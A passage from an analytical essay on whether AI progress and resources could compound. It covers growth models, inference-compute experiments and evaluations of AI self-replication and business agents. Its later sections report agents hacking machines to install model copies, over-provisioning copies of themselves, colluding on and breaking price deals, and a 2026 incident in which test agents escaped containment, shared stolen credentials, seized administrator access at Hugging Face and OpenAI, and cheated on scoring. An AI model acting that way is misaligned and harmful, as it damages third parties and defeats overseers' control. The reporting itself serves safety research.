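The amount of computing may also grow, because AI could design better chips, help build more of them, or earn the money to buy them. Suppose computing rises in proportion to A^q, so that each doubling of software brings q doublings of hardware. The exponent then becomes 1 + λ(1 + q) − β. In the slowing case, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, growth becomes super-exponential when q exceeds 0.25, meaning that hardware grows by more than about 19 percent with each doubling of software.

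*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with many research sectors. Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a vertical asymptote within six years. Bottlenecks don't reverse this result if task automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure depends on every trend in the simulation continuing, so the simulation is best taken as evidence that partial automation outside software can matter a great deal.

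Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they involve designing and building physical things.

### Retraining and the generation time

Software progress also has delays. The main training run of a leading model can occupy large data centres for months, and if every improvement has to wait for a new model, faster research won't speed up progress much.

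Forethought answers that AI developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if the figure is 75 percent. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the chance of three years' progress in one year changed by only about a percentage point.

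The arithmetic is right, but it relies on training runs shrinking towards zero. Ord shows how much depends on that assumption. In dA/dt = kA^r, every tiny gain begins to contribute to the next one immediately. In reality a gain contributes only after someone has built it into a working system, so capability rises in steps, each of which lasts one generation time. Ord therefore replaces the equation with

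A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)),

where n counts trips around the loop and f is the gain from one trip.

Suppose f(A) = A², A starts at 1, and each trip takes three months. In the continuous version, r = 2 and A reaches infinity after three months. The stepped version gives the numbers below.

| Months elapsed | A | Average doubling time in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 1.9 months |
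| 9 | 42 | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1,806 | 17 days |
| 15 | 3,263,442 | 8 days |

This growth is super-exponential, but A is finite at every date, because a generation time of three months allows only four generations a year and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any function f, however steep, and any fixed minimum generation time, however short. A loop with such a minimum can therefore grow super-exponentially but can't reach a vertical asymptote.

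Growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where this happens. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they don't shorten quickly enough. Their total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote. The gain per generation matters much less. Adding 1 to A in every generation is enough if the generations shorten fast enough.

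Ord's theorem also shows why the doubling time can mislead. Only a generation time that shrinks towards zero can produce an asymptote, but in the table the doubling time falls from three months to eight days while the generation time stays the same.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. The loop in which an agent redesigns its own scaffold already takes only seconds, but he expects that loop to stall. On this view, super-exponential growth without an asymptote is the default form of an intelligence explosion rather than a mathematical curiosity.

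Progress could still be worryingly fast without an asymptote. If the minimum generation time were a week, the lack of an asymptote would make little practical difference. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord finds it plausible that AI capability would go through four stages if each trip around the loop improves AI by a constant proportion. At first, people would do the research, and capability would grow exponentially at human speed. As AI took over more of the work, the generation time would fall and growth would become super-exponential. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would become exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability would level off as it approached a ceiling.

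If every trip doubled A, and the generation time fell from twelve months to a minimum of one month, the doubling time would also fall from twelve months to one and then stay there. Growth would be super-exponential only while the generation time was falling, with exponential growth before and after. This assumes that each trip multiplies A by the same factor. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear, and if the factor kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential.

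Nobody knows how high the ceiling is. Growth could stop before the limit of intelligence itself, either for lack of training data in some fields or at the limits of neural networks or silicon chips. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after full automation. They based this range largely on comparing AI training with human learning and then listing ways in which human learning could be better.

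### Why a stretch of data can't settle the course

Ord shows that we can't determine which course the loop is on by measuring it while it runs, unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve.

In the continuous model, the time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends at every level on the way up. Whether that sum is finite depends on f(A) at all levels, including those nobody has reached. A process could follow dA/dt = A² throughout the measured range but dA/dt = A above it, and so not reach infinity in finite time. It could also grow slowly throughout the measured range and then reach infinity in finite time.

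Even two smooth equations can be hard to tell apart. If dA/dt = A log A, growth is super-exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Ord thinks this form could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. When A is about 22,000, a 1 percent rise in A speeds growth by 1.1 percent under both this equation and dA/dt = A^1.1, which does have a vertical asymptote.

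The stepped model has the same problem, since nobody can observe how short future generations will be. Suppose some measure of capability, A, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Forecasters who assume dA/dt = kA^r would conclude that A will become infinite at a finite time. But if the monthly rate simply keeps rising by ten points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is about 1,300-fold in a year and never becomes infinite.

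Measurement error makes this worse, because small differences near the borderline lead to very different outcomes. In the example with β at 0.5 and 0.75, the accelerating and slowing loops are only half a doubling apart after three months. Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure capability.

Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as evidence against it. He would also consider how r has been changing, since an r that starts above 1 may be falling. He thinks it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later training in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. We can't tell from a growth curve alone how far or how fast those times can fall, because that depends on engineering.

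## Experiments: how much capability extra computing buys on hard tasks

An AI system that reinvests what it earns can multiply its computing power, but on a hard task this helps only if the extra computing makes the system more capable. Researchers have measured how much capability increases with computing by varying the amount used for training or inference while keeping the tasks fixed.

### What training buys

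During training, a language model predicts the next token in a text, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are. In 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws, equations that relate loss to the resources spent on training. Loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings of computing (1/0.05), or about a million times as much. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) points out that the Chinchilla study of 2022 found slightly worse returns.

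Geometric growth in computing therefore still reduces loss geometrically, but very slowly. The same essay estimates that training computing grows fourfold a year, and at that rate loss halves every ten years. Better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, which shortens the halving time to about five and a half years. They don't change the exponent, so halving the loss again still takes a million times as much computing.

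A small fall in loss can matter more than it seems. Loss is an average over tokens, and its effect multiplies over a long text. If loss, measured in natural logarithms, falls by 0.1, the probability the model gives a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Most tokens are also easy to predict, so a small change in the average may come from a large change on a few hard ones, such as the step that makes a proof work. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 law, each jump should have lowered loss by only about 19 percent, yet people could easily see the improvement.

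The money a model earns can also grow much faster than its loss falls. If each model earns enough to pay for the next training run, a company can keep multiplying its computing until it runs short of electricity, chips or data. At constant prices, a run 70 times as large costs 70 times as much, so income has to grow about as fast as computing. This is compounding by the company rather than by the AI system, and it requires customers to keep finding each model worth far more than the last.

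### What a larger token budget buys

A finished model can often do more with more inference compute. Experimenters control this with a token budget, the most tokens an agent may read and write during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest comparisons, run at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of hard tasks.

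Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier steps. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it learned after each one whether the answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget, in percentage points. The fourth column converts that gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets rose by very different amounts.

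| Tasks | Budget raised from and to | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still gaining at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 | One or two |
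| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 | Three |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 | None |

Performance on TerminalBench seems to respond weakly to extra computing only because the budget rose by little more than a third. With a starting budget of 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The mathematics result is less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

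McFadyen and colleagues think extra computing helps most where a model can use it to search, revise and check. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, but it has no similar test for medical advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it.

Even in the runs without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a run succeeded if any of its answers was correct. Someone using the model would still have to work out which answer to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On the medical tasks, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

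Cyberattack tasks have shown some of the largest gains. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest at a high one.

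Performance in these attack tests rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Measured in steps, capability therefore grows linearly when resources grow geometrically.

The same kind of result looks quite different when measured by task length. AISI estimates that the latest models' time horizon on short cyber tasks, at 80 percent success, rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grows sevenfold when the budget grows twentyfold, so each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by about 57 percent. If an agent's budget grew geometrically, its horizon would then grow geometrically too, with a doubling time about one and a half times the budget's.

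That 14-hour estimate is shaky. AISI had earlier capped budgets at 2.5 million tokens partly because models with more tokens succeeded too often to calculate a horizon. AISI's data on individual tasks give some independent support. Across 289 cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly as human working time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long took five to ten times as many tokens. This comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved and tokens spent on failed runs.

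Other experiments have found very little gain. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in the company's Claude Code scaffold with a budget of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary estimate of its time horizon barely changed. An agent can't benefit from a larger budget if it stops early. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought prompting the agents not to give up might have helped moderately.

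### Longer runs or more copies

An agent can use extra computing for one long run or for several copies working separately. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total computing, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten runs raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 63 to 65 percent, and three of the newer models did worse with the short runs.

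On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, splitting the token budget among copies helped only near the largest budgets, because each copy needed at least several hundred thousand tokens to make progress. The copies didn't communicate, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams of agents that divide up the work. It suggests that an agent that only starts more copies of itself will gain much less on mathematics than on exam questions.

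### Whether newer models gain more

Newer models score higher with large token budgets, and they keep improving at budgets where older models have nearly stopped. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, most of the newer models' advantage came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while token savings were uneven. A low token cap can therefore make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

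This doesn't show that newer models gain more from each extra token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in the gain per token. Performance eventually flattens for models from every period, but the largest useful token budget keeps growing. These findings would both hold if newer models start at a higher level and improve at about the same rate, but can use more tokens before they stop improving. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

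MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much inference computing to reach the same performance. An agent that can't retrain itself could therefore match a somewhat better model by using more computing on each task, but only until its own performance levels off.

Models can do far less without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes when it has to answer immediately. Frontier models' horizons without reasoning double about once a year, much more slowly than METR's horizons for agents that can reason and use tools. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that much of the recent progress depends on models using tokens to reason.

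### The half-life model

Extra attempts are one way to spend a larger budget, and their value depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If it completes half of the tasks of length h, its chance of completing a task of length L is

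2^(−L/h).

He called h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. This is the earlier formula for a chain of equally risky steps, with human time in place of the number of steps.

The agent has a 1 in 16 chance of completing a task that is four half-lives long, so if it starts over after every failure, it needs 16 attempts on average. If someone can reliably check the work after every half-life, the agent repeats only the part that went wrong. Each part takes two attempts on average, however long the whole task is. The last two columns of the table give the average amount of work, measured in half-lives, assuming every attempt runs to its end.

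| Task length, in half-lives | Chance of success per attempt | Work, starting again each time | Work, checking every half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 percent | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.25 percent | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.4 percent | 2,048 | 16 |

An agent that noticed each mistake immediately and restarted would need about 22 half-lives of work for the four-half-life task, still far more than 8, instead of 64.

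More generally, starting again takes L × 2^(L/h) units of computing, while checking after every stretch of length m takes L × 2^(m/h), which is proportional to L, plus the computing used by the checks. With reliable checks, an agent that doubles its resources can take on tasks twice as long, so geometric growth in resources produces geometric growth in task length. Without them, doubling its resources adds less than one half-life to the length of the tasks it can take on, so the same growth in resources produces roughly linear growth in task length.

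### How well the half-life model fits

Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

A constant failure rate over the length of a task fits human results poorly. METR's human testers succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply well under 1 percent success on twelve-hour tasks, but the testers succeeded on more than 20 percent. People may be better than AI systems at repairing earlier mistakes. The human data also mix testers of different ability, which alone would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

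In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant during a task. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives a success rate of 2^(−(L/h)^k). The extra parameter, k, determines how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, this is the half-life model, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

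With k at 0.6, an agent has a 20 percent chance on a task four times its 50 percent horizon, and would need about five attempts instead of 16. But it is less reliable on short tasks, and the length of task it can complete 99 percent of the time falls from about a seventieth of that horizon to less than a thousandth. METR's own type of curve, which fits slightly better, makes that length about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. Nobody knows which curve is right, so the data are of little help for work that needs very high reliability.

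The apparent fall in the failure rate may come from mixing easier and harder tasks. Suppose that an agent's half-life is four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It completes 36 percent of two-hour tasks and 25 percent of four-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, it would complete only 13 percent of four-hour tasks, which is 36 percent squared. The agent therefore seems to fail less often as it goes on, even though its failure rate never changes during a task, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

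Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like nearly all of those in METR's newer data could arise this way, or even from failure rates that rise during a task. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

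Differences between tasks make retrying less useful than average success rates would imply. In the example, an agent facing a four-hour task needs two attempts on average if the task is of the easier kind and about 65,000 if it is of the harder kind. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 percent of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. After several failures on the same task, an agent would often do better to change its approach than to retry.

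Zhao also tested whether long tasks are harder from the start, using chains of arithmetic in which each step depends on the last. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 87 percent of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72 percent when it continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level for a short chain. This supports checking work in parts, at least where a reliable check exists.

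### The dispute over cost

Rising time horizons would be much less useful for compounding if the computing needed to achieve them were rising even faster. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this might be happening. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50 percent horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent with a two-hour horizon needs $20 for such a task, its hourly cost is $10.

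METR hadn't published costs in that form, so Ord estimated them from a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grew with the money allowed per task. Runs still unfinished at a given spending level counted as failures. Ord found the point on each curve where the hourly cost was lowest. That cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

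He also marked where each curve had nearly flattened, so that spending 10 percent more lengthened the horizon by only 1 percent. Hourly costs there were often 10 to 100 times as high as at the first point. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 per hour. Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points, which he took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the chart included few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from an older model's prices, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

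A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion by pricing individual runs. For each model, it took the tasks the model had completed that were close in length to its 50 percent horizon. It multiplied the number of tokens used by the model's average price per token, then divided the result by the cost of having a person do the same task. This cost ratio was about 3 percent for the latest models and showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

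The two methods give very different cost estimates for the same model. In the reanalysis, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task before GPT-5's horizon reaches that range. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to tasks of all lengths, so a few successes on much longer tasks can raise it. Ord's method takes a budget large enough to cover those long tasks and divides it by the shorter horizon, a little like dividing the price of a four-hour job by 1.6 hours. The reanalysis estimates that this overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies so much between models could easily create or hide a trend.

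The reanalysis also estimated how fast horizons would have grown if companies had capped spending at a set fraction of the human cost. For each task length, it multiplied the chance that the agent succeeds by the chance that a successful run stays under the limit. The spending-capped horizon is the longest task length for which this product is at least 50 percent. Its doubling time was between 3.0 and 3.3 months with no limit and with limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost. The strictest limits excluded some models, which left fewer data points for estimating the trend.

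These results have a selection problem because the 3 percent figure includes only successful runs. An agent may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length, and the tasks it fails might have been expensive to complete. At a 50 percent success rate, there is also one failed run to pay for per success, which raises the figure to about 6 percent if both cost the same, before adding the cost of checking which runs succeeded. Including failed runs in the reanalysis raised costs noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but there was still no upward trend. Cost ratios also stayed well below 1 at the 80 percent horizon, where failures are rarer.

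The reanalysis is more convincing about the trend, because it uses more models and the actual tokens from each run. It doesn't establish the cost of pushing an agent well past its horizon, where the agent succeeds too rarely to give a typical price. Ord's flattening curves are more relevant to that question, since they show that extra spending eventually improves a given model's performance very little.

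Waiting for a better model can be cheaper than spending more on an old one. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If software work followed the same trend, Ord's $350 an hour for o3 would drop below the human engineer's $120 in about five months.

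## Tests and incidents: whether AI agents gather resources by themselves

To compound by itself, an agent would have to get money or machines without depending on people, and put copies of itself to work on the extra computing power. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, 2025) splits this ability into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there without people regaining control.

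The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, and in another it faces the kind of identity check that banks use. In a harder family, the agent has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. All the tasks run in a closed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds in only 7 percent of independent attempts would be credited with solving a task about half the time.

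Models could rent machines and copy weights out of lightly protected systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* summary, they also handled cryptocurrency well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so the scores may understate their abilities.

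Later models did much better. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. Models were still best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. That weakness matters a great deal for compounding because a rented machine doesn't add to an agent's growth until a working copy runs on it.

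RepliBench also scores each ability separately. An agent with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13 percent of the time, if the chances were independent. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

### Copying from machine to machine

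Palisade Research, a security research group, combined several of these stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a vulnerable computer, install an AI model on it and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives the results for two families of commercial models.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
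|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 percent | 14 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81 percent | 72 percent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33 percent | 15 percent |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months, and nearly all of the last increase came from routine engineering. Opus 4.5 already got full control of the target computer in every run where it didn't refuse, but it rarely got the copied model working, which Opus 4.6 usually did.

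These commercial models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a less capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). When Qwen3.5-122B did the copying, it succeeded in 19 percent of runs on the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9 percent on a second target and 6 percent on a third. A smaller, newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 percent of runs on the first target.

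In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each copy made one more copy, which took 54 minutes on average, so the number of copies grew linearly. Growth would be geometric if the older copies also kept making new ones.

Palisade has a public simulator for that case. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports the simulator's upper bound as 13,000 copies of Opus 4.6 within twelve hours. You get the same number if every copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes, 81 percent of attempts succeed and no copy is lost, since 1.81^16 is about 13,000. But Opus 4.6 wasn't copying itself, and with Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent success rate, the same calculation gives about 100 copies. With the 6 percent that Qwen3.5-122B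 reached on its third target, it gives two or three.

Real systems would be much harder targets. Each test machine had a single, easy flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. It also had chips powerful enough to run the model, and the prompt gave its address. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and suitably equipped would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step. Nobody tried to remove the copies.

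### Copying without instructions

Palisade measured whether agents could copy themselves when told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would do so unprompted. The researchers put 21 models in charge of an online service and gave them problems, such as a surge in demand, that an agent could solve by adding copies of itself. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to add more copies than the job needed.

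The models differed widely. In ten trials of the demand problem, Qwen-2.5-72B added too many copies every time, averaging 6.6 per trial. Claude Sonnet 4 added two per trial, which was enough, and never overshot. An instruction not to use extra resources helped some models more than others. With it, OpenAI's o4-mini went from overshooting in 60 percent of trials to none, but Qwen3-32B, running without written reasoning, only fell from 100 to 70 percent.

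AISI, by contrast, had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by late 2025. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' agents were adding copies as part of their job, on machines they already managed. Their behavior is evidence that some models are careless with computing power, but only weak evidence that they would seek it elsewhere. The experiment also didn't test whether the extra copies made more copies.

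### Agents that run a business

An agent that doesn't steal computers has to earn the money for them. Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, measures how well agents run a simulated vending machine for a year. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and it goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to Epoch AI, the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

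*Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in late November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of $5,478 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with $4,967 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $3,839. These averages don't show the spread between runs, which IntuitionLabs describes as high.

Gemini's money grew elevenfold in a year. If it grew exponentially, it doubled about every three and a half months. But a steady profit of $415 a month would lead to the same final balance without compounding. Tracking the balance over time would help distinguish the two, as would comparing agents that start with different amounts.

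The rules of the simulation make steady profit more likely than geometric growth. Early on, an agent can reinvest its takings in more stock, and a larger balance may get it through a late delivery. Once it can afford to keep its one machine full, more money doesn't bring in more customers. Even a perfect agent would then earn a roughly constant income, so its balance would rise in a roughly straight line.

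Running costs could also be large. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent pays $100 per million output tokens and produces 60 to 100 million of them per run. If both figures are right, it pays $6,000 to $10,000 a year for its own computing, roughly ten times what it pays in daily fees. An agent might gain more by doing the same work with half the tokens than by negotiating better prices.

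In a 2026 version, three agents ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about twice the best balance of November 2025, but the rivals make the two tests hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon undercut it.

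Another 2026 simulation gives agents more room to reinvest. They run a fictional company that starts with $1 million, which they can spend on marketing that could bring in customers and thus more money to spend. Most of the agents lost money, even though this test gave them the best opportunity to grow their holdings. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than they started with, and every model did worse than a program that followed fixed rules.

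There is less evidence from real businesses. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with AI agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Total sales, before costs, were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The business grew from one machine to seven, but people installed the machines, and the agents paid Andon Labs for physical work such as restocking.

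In Project Vend, which Anthropic describes as a logical next step after the simulation, a language model ran a small real shop. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop did better in its second phase, after a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. People made the changes, so the improvement isn't an example of an agent using its earnings to earn more.

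### Cases of agents taking access and computing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the main account. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards. They were working on a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved.

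The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got internet access and set up a message board to share what they found. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate runs took part between July 7 and 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

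One gain led to another. On July 10, two days after regaining internet access, an agent shared 14 sets of login credentials for Hugging Face. By the next day agents were running commands on the company's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator access to several groups of its machines. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. They also pooled the computing power of their separate test runs, and OpenAI believes this made them far more capable together than any one agent would have been.

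The case fits Omohundro's argument in two ways. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so the agents mostly gathered resources when what they already had was not enough. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

It is much less clear whether the agents' resources grew geometrically. OpenAI's timeline gives the dates of major steps, but no daily count of the machines or computing power the agents held. The steps seemed to speed up. After first getting internet access in late May, agents took a month to gain administrator rights on a shared internal system. In July, they took only four days to go from renewed internet access to control of many Hugging Face machines. But the research model was still in training for part of that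 time, the targets differed, and the last major step took another week.

The agents' work on Hugging Face also didn't raise their scores. Most already had the answers, which they had obtained by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring system required more. An agent can therefore use access to get more access without getting better at its original task.

The incident also shows that losses can be uneven. The agents lost little that they couldn't quickly replace until OpenAI began stopping them all. In early July, their heavy use crashed the shared system, and OpenAI wiped the message board during the rebuild, before it understood what the board was for. Agents had a new board and internet access the day the rebuild finished. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test runs, and it later locked away the research model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning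 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

Other cases are less well documented. OpenAI's agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped a test environment, and that both companies largely blamed operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible.

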